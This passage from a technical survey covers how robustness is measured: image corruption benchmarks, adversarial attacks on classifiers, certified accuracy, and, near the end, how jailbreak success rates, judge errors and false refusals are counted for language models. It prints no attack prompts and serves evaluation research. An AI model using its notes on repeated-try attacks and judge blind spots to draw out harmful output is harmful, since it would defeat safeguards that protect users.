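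Sliced Wasserstein distance is a partial remedy. It projects the data onto many random lines, computes the one-dimensional distance on each, and averages the results. Each one-dimensional distance can be computed by sorting the values, as *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) explains, and its sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. However, the average differs from W₁. If one feature out of ten rises by 10 in every case, W₁ is 10 but the sliced distance is about 2.6, because most random lines point in other directions. With 3,072 features, the sliced distance is about 0.14, so a large change in a single feature may be hard to notice.

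Entropic regularisation adds a penalty that favours plans which spread the mass widely. This makes the calculation faster, and for a fixed penalty the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any dimension, although the constant grows quickly as the penalty gets smaller. The penalty also distorts the distance. Suppose two identical distributions each have half their mass at 0 and half at 1. The best plan without a penalty leaves everything in place, giving a distance of 0. Under a very strong penalty, the plan moves half of the mass at each point to the other, giving a distance of 0.5. Testers can correct for this by computing the distance from each distribution to itself under the same penalty and subtracting the average of the two results, which restores a distance of 0 here.

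## Experiments with noise and corrupted inputs

Random noise is the easiest kind of stress to test, because the tester can generate as much as needed and the correct answers stay the same. The tester still has to choose what noise to add, how much to add, and how to combine the scores, and these choices can determine which model looks most robust.

### Gaussian noise on five data sets

Levene and Harris trained five small networks, each with at most three hidden layers. They applied noise to numerical inputs, with a standard deviation equal to σ times that of each input, and raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Their "robustness curve" plots their 95% bound on the MSE or Brier score, divided by the score without noise. The table gives their results with noise on every numerical input.

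| Network predicts | Inputs | Clean score | σ at which the bound doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths | 1 | MSE 10.2 | 0.055 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 1 | MSE 12.8 | 0.073 |
| Heart disease | 28 | Brier 0.1059 | Not reached (1.94 times at σ = 1) |
| Breast cancer | 30 | Brier 0.0203 | 0.30 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | Brier 0.0137 | 0.15 |

By these ratios, the heart disease network tolerates more than six times as much noise as the MNIST network, although twice the MNIST network's clean score is only 0.027, about a quarter of the heart disease network's clean score. According to the fitted curves, the MNIST network has the lower error bound until σ is about 0.37. At σ = 1, its bound is about 0.40, compared with 0.205 for the heart disease network. A score of 0.40 is nearly as bad as giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, which would score 0.45.

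Levene and Harris also ran versions in which each input value received noise only with probability p. Under the approximation derived earlier for small noise, the added error is proportional to pσ², so the σ that doubles the error should be twice as high at p = 25% as at p = 100%. The breast cancer network's results match this almost exactly, with error doubling at σ = 0.605 for p = 25% and 0.303 for p = 100%. The MNIST network's error doubles at 0.465 and 0.153, a factor of three, so a tester can't safely calculate the effect of one noise setting from another.

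The curves are S-shaped, and each is fitted with a Gompertz function, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. The index that ranks the cancer-deaths network as most robust measures each curve's rise as a fraction of its own range from floor to ceiling. That network's fitted ceiling is 242 times its clean error. At σ = 1 the bound has risen to over 90 times the clean error, but this is only 39% of the way to the ceiling, so it counts as slow growth on the index. The MNIST network ranks last because its curve has covered 94% of its range, although its ceiling is only 31 times its clean error.

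They also mark a "knee" on each curve, where the slow rise ends. At the knee, the bound is 1.18 times the clean score for heart disease, 2.8 times for MNIST and 17.6 times for cancer deaths. They recommend using the knee as a limit for the three classifiers and the doubling point for the other two networks. Neither limit accounts for how much error a user can accept. A hospital would do better to set a maximum Brier score and find the noise level at which the network exceeds it.

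Levene and Harris acknowledge that the two regression results are only a proof of concept. Each data set has 31 points, and they tested the networks on the same points they had trained them on, which tends to lower the clean error and inflate the ratio. The only input for predicting cancer deaths is the calendar year, which has a standard deviation of about 9 years over the 31 consecutive years. The error bound therefore doubles when the noise in the date is about half a year, but nobody is likely to record the year with that much noise.

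The bound also depends on the size of the test set. Over 1,000 MNIST digits, the effects of noise largely average out, so the bound is close to the average score. With 31 points, the results vary more between repetitions, and the bound is further above the average.

### ImageNet-C

Gaussian noise is only one way an image can deteriorate. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to photographs from the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, giving 75 corrupted versions of the test set, together called ImageNet-C.

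They score a network by its errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network. Let E(s,c) be the error rate for corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) for the network / Σₛ E(s,c) for AlexNet,

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. A relative version subtracts each network's clean error first:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] for the network / Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] for AlexNet.

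CE and relative CE can disagree about whether a newer network is better. ResNet-50, the newer network, has a clean error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Under elastic transformation, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the image, AlexNet's average error is 64.6%, and ResNet-50's CE of 85% implies an error of about 54.9%. ResNet-50 therefore makes fewer errors, but its error is 31.0 points higher than on clean images, while AlexNet's is 21.1 points higher. This gives ResNet-50 a relative CE of about 147% (146% in the paper, which uses unrounded figures).

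Across all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the apparent gain came from better accuracy. This is a fair reading of the drops in accuracy, but the comparison favours AlexNet, which classifies only 56.5% of clean images correctly and so can't lose more than 56.5 points under any corruption. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's relative CE is 104%, even though it gets about 71% of images wrong and AlexNet gets 88.6% wrong.

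Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions different weights in the mCE. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under changes in brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise, which scatters pixels of the wrong colour over the image. Cutting a network's error by one percentage point therefore lowers its mCE 1.6 times as much for brightness as for impulse noise.

Despite these problems, the benchmark showed differences that clean accuracy did not. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a lower mCE (73.4% against 76.7%). Testing many corruptions also showed that noise removal can make overall performance worse. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-removal filter on the images first, ResNet-50's mCE rose to 82.1%, probably because the filter blurred images with other kinds of damage.

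### The choice of corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the real world. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although a car's camera may encounter fog every week but never frosted glass. Four of the corruptions are kinds of blur and one is a change in brightness, so cutting the corruption error (CE) by 10 points for every blur lowers the mean corruption error (mCE) by 2.7 points, while the same cut for brightness lowers it by 0.7. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that this makes ImageNet-C unbalanced, since robustness to blur is no more valuable than robustness to changes in lighting. A tester who knows where a model will be used can correct this by weighting the corruptions by their frequency there, but no single set of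 weights suits every use.

Another problem arises when the training data resemble the test corruptions. Developers often augment their training data with altered copies of the images. To keep the test fair, they leave out the corruptions in the benchmark, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this isn't enough. They trained networks on images altered in various ways other than motion blur, then tested them on motion blur. Geometric alterations helped a great deal, but colour alterations did not. The augmentation method they used overlays several altered copies of an image, and slightly shifted copies look like blur when overlaid.

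They then compared 512 augmentation schemes on CIFAR-10. For each, they measured the distance in a network's features between each test corruption and the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6. When they tested published augmentation methods on new corruptions, chosen to look different from the original ones, much of the improvement disappeared, though some methods still beat the baseline.

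The distance to the closest augmentation predicts the error better than a distance between whole distributions. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of training images with impulse noise fell, the distance between the average features grew steadily, but the error stayed low until almost none were left. Wasserstein distance would have the same problem. If 5% of the training images have impulse noise and the rest have motion blur, 95% of the mass has to move, although the network has seen enough examples of impulse noise to do well.

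### Image models trained on web data

Web images used to train models probably include most ordinary corruptions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a large collection of web images used for training, and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed images like those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on web images may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar corruptions.

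Their replacement uses six artificial distortions, each at five strengths. One, called Mosaic, rebuilds the photograph from small unrelated pictures of similar colour, and another covers it with hundreds of geometric shapes. As evidence that the new distortions are less familiar, Li and colleagues report a Fréchet distance of about 70 between LAION and the new images, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The Fréchet distance here is the squared W₂ distance between normal distributions fitted to image features. They also cite the models' lower scores, but this is weaker evidence because they had set the strongest level so that either people or one particular model would do no better than chance.

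They tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose models and 19 people on a task with 16 classes. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of them, averaged over the five strengths.

| | All six distortions | Mosaic | Geometric shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (best overall) | 67.5 | 48.8 | 81.0 |
| A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet | 19.9 | 28.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 60.9 |
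| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 40.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 34.3 |

The best model beats the best person overall but not on Mosaic. People had only 2.5 seconds to view each image, and some models may have recognised the background when almost nothing of the object was visible. A higher score therefore does not prove that a model is better at recognising the object. Training on the distortions raised one model's accuracy on Mosaic from 45.2% to 80.6%, which shows that the images still contain usable information and that the benchmark will stop being informative once developers train on it.

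Among 40 models that did fairly well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so about one in six pairs of models changed order.

Recent tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also suggest that the damage that looks most severe to people is not always what harms a model most. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), models often coped with severe noise and compression, but enlarging the image or slightly distorting its geometry lowered scores by up to 34 percentage points. Tests that only increase the severity of a familiar corruption may therefore miss a model's main weakness.

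Accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to robustness under corruption. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions on which the two were only weakly correlated. Robustness is also hard to judge when clean accuracy is low. *BRUCE* (2026), which reports both average and maximum degradation, describes GPT-4.1 as capable but spatially fragile on a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions. GPT-4.1's clean accuracy on these questions was one of the highest, at 21.74%, but guessing would score 25% if each question has four options and one right answer.

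### Typing errors, formatting and paraphrase

A question with typing errors, stray characters or different wording is the language-model counterpart of a blurred photograph. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight standard tests without changing the correct answers. A language model checked samples of every type of alteration, and people checked samples of the riskiest types. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question still contained everything needed to answer it.

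They group the alterations by type and report the worst drop in each group, which is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy under the most harmful alteration. The following figures are in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
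| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The larger models cope better with padding, but typos and spacing lower every model's score by at least 6 points. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found similar results for 18 open models, using typos based on each language's keyboard layout. Both small and large models lost accuracy, and adding more worked examples to the prompt did not make them more robust. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning reduced its average drop under the most harmful typing changes only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

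The worst drop depends on how many alterations the tester tries, since each one is another chance to find a bad result, so worst drops from groups of different sizes are not strictly comparable. Romanou and colleagues also report the range in accuracy between the best and worst alterations. For most models, this is nearly the same as the worst drop, because the alterations seldom improve accuracy much. Testing alterations one at a time can understate their combined effect. On one test, pairs of alterations lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by up to about 45%.

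Their third measure describes how often the same question changes between right and wrong. If a model answers question i correctly in a share qᵢ of its versions, the variance of its results splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of qᵢ across questions + average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

The second part comes from the wording, and its share of the total variance is the brittleness score. Suppose one model answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and always fails the other 20, while another answers each question correctly in 80% of its wordings. Average accuracy does not distinguish them, since it is 80% for both. Their total variance is also the same, at 0.16, but the first model has a brittleness score of 0% and the second has 100%.

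Brittleness is also a ratio, so it can be high even when few answers depend on the wording. A model that always answers 95 questions correctly and gets another 5 right in half of their versions has a brittleness of 51%. A weaker model that is always right on 50 questions, always wrong on 40 and right in half of the versions of the other 10 has a brittleness of only 10%, although twice as many of its answers depend on the wording. Romanou and colleagues report a brittleness of roughly half for most open models and above 25% for the commercial ones. They ran each question version once, so some of this may be ordinary randomness in the models' answers, and they describe the wording component as an upper bound.

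Studies differ on whether changing the wording also changes how models rank. Romanou and colleagues found that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rankings mostly stayed the same when questions were paraphrased, although 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and only one did better.

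These findings are mostly compatible, because the 63% counts any change in order, however small. If two adjacent models in a ranking of six swap places, the Spearman rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.94, and two such swaps bring it to 0.89. In the experiments without worked examples, split words and extra spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, equivalent to about two swaps. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the order much more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. A lead of a point or two on one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model is better, but large differences usually remain after paraphrasing.

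### From random noise to an attacker

A noise test can estimate how a model will perform under the kind and amount of noise the tester chose, and repeating the test with new random noise shows how much that estimate varies. The estimate is useful if the noise resembles what the model will receive in use. It does not show that the model will withstand an attacker, who chooses changes to the input after seeing which ones cause errors.

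If 1 in 200 rewordings of a question makes a model give a wrong answer, a tester who tries ten at random has a 5% chance of finding a failure. Someone who tries a thousand has a 99% chance, even without knowing anything about the model. An attacker who can use the model's responses to guide the search may need far fewer attempts. For images, the worst change can be much more harmful than random noise, as the earlier calculation for a linear model showed.

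Experiments confirm that a network can be robust to ordinary image changes without being robust to adversarial attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken. On sequences of slightly altered images, such as frames that gradually tilt or brighten, its predictions changed about 41% less often than the original network's. Conversely, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* that most models trained on adversarial examples remain vulnerable to other kinds of noise.

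## Experiments with adversarial attacks

An attack on an image classifier is usually an automated search. In a white-box attack, the software has access to the network's weights, so it can compute how the loss changes with each pixel, move the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trim the total change back to the attack budget, and repeat. A black-box attack uses only the network's outputs for images the attacker submits. Either search may miss an error that exists, which affects every measure based on attacks.

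### Robust accuracy, success rate and the smallest change

For each test image, let r be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, with r = 0 if it is already wrong. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images with r > ε. It equals the clean accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. The median of r is the budget at which robust accuracy reaches 50%, so it summarises robustness without a budget chosen in advance.

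Testers know only the smallest error-causing change that their attacks found. In *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) set the size of this change, r, to infinity when an attack found no error, so a weak attack can give a classifier an infinite median r.

Attack success rate is usually calculated only over the inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) calculated it this way for 18 ImageNet networks in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*. For the same attack and budget, the success rate is then 1 minus the ratio of robust to clean accuracy. A network whose accuracy falls from 95% to 70% has a success rate of 26%, and one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 64% has a success rate of 20%. The second network has the lower success rate even though it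 makes more errors under attack (36% compared with 30%).

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. In one of Su and colleagues' settings, an attack succeeded only if the network's raw score for the wrong class exceeded the scores for all other classes by a fixed margin. Under this definition, the success rate against a small network, MobileNet-0.50-160, was close to zero, although this network was one of the most vulnerable when measured by distance. Raw scores have different ranges in different networks, and halving all of a network's raw scores would leave its decisions unchanged but make a fixed margin harder to reach.

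### The choice of distance

Saralajew and colleagues measured the accuracy of digit classifiers under three kinds of limit on the attack. The table gives the percentage of MNIST test digits still classified correctly after the most effective attack tried on each digit.

| Classifier | Clean | Each pixel changes by up to 0.3 | Euclidean distance up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
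| Ordinary network | 99 | 0 | 50 | 73 |
| Adversarially trained network | 99 | 93 | 52 | 1 |
| Prototype classifier | 97 | 4 | 77 | 85 |

Adversarial training means training on attacked images, here with the same per-pixel limit of 0.3. The resulting network is by far the best of the three under that limit, but by far the worst when the attacker may change a few pixels completely. The prototype classifier, which compares each digit with stored patterns, does poorly under the per-pixel limit and well when only a few pixels change.

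The adversarially trained network's median per-pixel distance is 0.38, so its accuracy falls from 93% at a limit of 0.3 to 50% at 0.38. Testing only at 0.3 would not show this drop.

For photographs, accuracy under attack also depends on the distance used to limit the changes. A CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and colleagues published in 2019 has 59.53% accuracy under the usual per-pixel limit, according to RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. The same network has only 8.3% accuracy in *Mind the box* (2021), which limits the sum of the changes over all pixels.

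Wasserstein distance can also limit the size of an attack. It treats an image's brightness as mass and measures the least movement, in mass times distance, needed to turn one image into another. Suppose a white dot on a black background holds a tenth of an image's brightness. Moving the dot by one pixel gives a distance of 0.1, although two pixels change by the maximum amount. Brightening every pixel slightly fits within a per-pixel limit, but no transport plan can produce this change because it adds brightness. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) built attacks with a Wasserstein limit of 0.1 and reduced ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers to 3% accuracy. Training against these attacks raised accuracy under attack to 76%. This result can't be ranked against one for a per-pixel limit, because each limit allows changes that the other forbids.

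### How weak attacks inflated the results

A better search can only lower robust accuracy, so using a poor attack is the easiest way to report a high figure, and researchers have often done so by accident. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker but leave the errors no further from the original inputs. For example, if a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few levels, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient-based search no direction to follow.

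Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscating the gradients that attackers use. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using methods that included approximating missing gradients.

A black-box attack that beats white-box attacks is a warning sign, since the white-box attacker has more information. *Mind the box* reports a network with 79.4% clean accuracy. One gradient-based attack left its accuracy at 78.6%, which looks like near-perfect robustness. Two other gradient-based attacks each lowered it to about 33%, and a black-box attack lowered it to 20.2%. When the tester counted an image as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeded, accuracy was 16.9%.

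Croce and Hein combined four attacks in this way in AutoAttack (2020), a fixed suite that testers can run without tuning it to each network. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the ranking, reports that almost all the robust accuracies it checked were lower under AutoAttack than in the original publications. In a late-2020 version of the ranking, the best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 65.87%. An undefended network scored 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack, and four published defences scored between 0% and 1.35% under attack.

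A fixed suite of attacks makes results comparable, but it may suit some defences better than others. RobustBench excludes networks with zero gradients, networks that make random choices, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these designs often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the network more robust. It also invites adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence.

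A better search lowers some scores much more than others. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) improved the starting points of a standard attack and abandoned images that seemed too hard to break. One defence's score fell from 55.00% to 36.70%, while three others fell by only 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. RobustBench already listed the first defence at 36.64%, so the original 55% came from a weak attack.

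### RobustBench in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the ranking's figures for 186 defended networks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Test and limit | Networks | Mean robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
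| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The best CIFAR-10 result under the per-pixel limit has risen by about nine points since late 2020, but the newest network in the ranking dates from 2024. Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. Where Bunzel could find an undefended network with exactly the same architecture, the defended one was 4 to 14 points less accurate on average, depending on the test.

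Small leads in the ranking mean little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested networks on a quarter of the images, left out part of AutoAttack, and reported scores about half a point higher than RobustBench's. Four consecutive networks in the 2020 ranking were within half a point of each other.

An accuracy of 100% may not be the right target either, because some attacks change what the image shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) collected the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that its best network got wrong under AutoAttack. People and GPT-4 labelled the clean and attacked versions, and the researchers used these labels to class 727 of the attacked images as invalid. Leaving these out would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The paper puts average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the limit it predicts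 for networks as training grows. The study was small and GPT-4 was one of its four labellers, so the exact ceiling is uncertain, though the invalid images put it below 100%.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the 8/255 limit allows unrealistically strong attacks, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the resulting images. This objection matters for systems that have such a detector. However, AutoAttack was not designed to avoid detection, and an attacker who knew about the detector could search for images that also evade it.

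In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe small pixel changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. They consider robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient for security. The table supports their claim that the problem is largely unsolved, since the best ImageNet network still misclassifies 38% of images when each colour value may change by only 4 steps.

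### Certified accuracy

A proof can establish that no change within the budget causes an error. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of cases for which a verifier proves robustness within the budget. For the same model and budget,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

A formal verifier calculates limits on a network's outputs for all inputs within the budget. It certifies an image if these limits guarantee that the correct class always scores highest. Fast verifiers use loose limits, so they may fail to certify a safe image. A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper limit on the share of images that complete verification could certify.

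Randomised smoothing works for networks that are too large for such calculations. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. Suppose this class wins a share p of the votes. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance d, its share is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The class keeps its majority as long as d is below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

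The true p is unknown, so the tester must estimate a lower bound from a sample of votes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies and an uncertainty level of 0.001. Under the standard formula, even a unanimous vote then gives a lower bound of only 0.9993 and a radius of about 3.2σ. A larger radius would require more copies or more noise. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, and it covers the voting procedure, not the original network on its own.

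Certified accuracy falls quickly as the perturbation radius grows. The system in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) classifies 85.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its certified accuracy is 44.3% at a radius of 0.75 and 12.5% at a radius of 2.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can differ widely. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) studies attacks that replace 2.4% of a traffic sign image with a patch. The defence masks parts of the image and classifies the masked versions.

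| Network and training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under an actual patch |
|---|---|---|
| Wide CNN, ordinary training | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Wide CNN, trained for masked images | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained for masked images | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The new training raised the wide CNN's certified accuracy by 51.8 points but its accuracy under the patch by only 8.1. Many of the newly certified images must therefore have been classified correctly under the patch already, although the defence could not certify them before. The wide CNN's true robust accuracy is between 53.5% and 80.9%. The upper figure is probably too high, because the patches targeted the undefended network, and a patch designed to defeat the masking might cause more errors.

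### Probabilities under attack

RobustBench ranks networks by accuracy, which doesn't measure how confident they are in their wrong predictions. An attack that lowers a sick patient's predicted probability of disease to just below the threshold adds much less to the Brier score than one that lowers it almost to zero, but robust accuracy counts one error in both cases.

The Brier score under attack therefore depends on what the attack maximises. AutoAttack targets accuracy, so the Brier score on the images it produces may be far below the worst possible score. To find the worst case, the search has to maximise the squared error itself. This also reveals damage that robust accuracy doesn't measure. If an attack raises a healthy patient's probability from 0.05 to 0.45, the decision at a threshold of 0.5 stays correct, but the squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.2025.

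Recalibration is unreliable here because the attacker controls how often attacks occur. Suppose that 90% of unaltered films with a forecast of 0.9 show disease, and that attacked films with the same forecast never do. If 10% of the films with this forecast are attacked, the correct probability of disease is 81%, and if half are, it is 45%. A hospital could recalibrate for either proportion of attacked films, but an attacker could then change that proportion.

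### Repeated tries on language models

An attacker targeting an image classifier starts from a particular image and may change it only slightly. Rando and colleagues point out that attacks on language models have no such limit, since any prompt that draws out a harmful response counts. Researchers therefore report attack success rates instead of robust accuracy for a given size of change. The simplest version uses a fixed set of prompts. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking the company retired in January 2025, counted seriously harmful responses to 1,000 human-written prompts. Such a count measures how a model responds to those prompts, but not what a determined attacker could achieve by adapting prompts to the model.

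Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because published rates usually give the share of harmful requests that succeed, not the share of attempts. A request may count as a success if one of many responses is harmful. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

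| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |

The last column comes from a comparison in a published study, which reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one against the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% was based on a single response. The two rates measure different things, so comparing them doesn't establish which method is more effective.

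They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one try each, although it used a different judge and settings. Most of the elaborate attacks in that study had success rates below 60% on this model, even with about 50 tries. A new attack should therefore at least beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

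A tester can't convert an average one-try rate into a many-try rate with the formula above, because p varies between requests. Suppose each of 100 requests has a 1% chance of success per try. After 100 tries each, about 63 will have succeeded at least once. If instead one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average per try is still 1%, but only one request will have succeeded after any number of tries. Reporting the number of successes for each request would let readers calculate either rate.

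The prompts may also be poor evidence of harm. One study reported success rates above 80% for prompts about political activities and concluded that the models were breaking OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts and found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

### Errors by automated judges

A harmful response has no fixed label like "cat" or "dog", so testers commonly use another language model as a judge. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

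α(1 − FNR) + (1 − α)FPR,

where FNR and FPR are the judge's own error rates. Two models with the same α can therefore get different scores if the judge makes different errors on their responses.

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two models. Both models have a true success rate of 50%, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge misses 24% of harmful responses from the first model and 10% from the second, and wrongly flags 16% and 30% of the harmless ones. The researchers also cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error on other models.

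If people label a sample of responses from each model, a tester can estimate the judge's error rates and use them to solve for α, the true rate of harmful responses, as in the earlier method for label shift. This works badly when harmful responses are rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, more than 90% of the flagged responses are harmless, and even a small error in the estimated false positive rate can be larger than α itself.

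The judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate more when an attack gets many tries per request. If a model never produces a harmful response but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random, the measured success rate is 1% with one try per request and 98% with 392. False negatives matter less with many tries, because a judge that misses one harmful response may catch the next, unless it misses all responses of that kind.

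Rando and colleagues also note that many judges count any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. They add that a defence may score almost perfectly if it includes a filter that resembles the judge. The filter blocks what the judge would flag, but harmful responses that the judge misses still get through.

### What a clean result is worth

A test in which no attack succeeds is reassuring only if attacks would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change our beliefs. Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful responses to a share p of prompts and an acceptable model to half that share. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the odds that the model is the unsafe one are multiplied by

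[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Cutting these odds to a tenth takes 458 prompts for p = 1% and about 4,600 for p = 0.1%. At p = 0.1%, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the odds by only 23%. Kaur concludes that tests of ordinary size are adequate for common harms but nearly uninformative about rare ones. The calculation assumes that prompts are independent and that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, so the real evidence may be weaker.

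By the same reasoning, a high attack success rate is not enough to make an attack a good test. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A failed attempt leaves those odds unchanged if the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both.

### False refusals

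A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Rando and colleagues use this case to argue that any test of a defence must also measure usefulness. The measure usually paired with attack success rate is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. If a refusal counts as a positive, this is the false positive rate, and the share of harmful requests that the model answers is the false negative rate.

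Suppose a stricter filter lowers the share of harmful requests answered from 20% to 5% and raises false refusals from 1% to 8%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million requests the filter prevents 150 more harmful answers and refuses about 70,000 more harmless requests. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers are instructions someone could use to kill many people, but it is hard to defend if they are mild insults.

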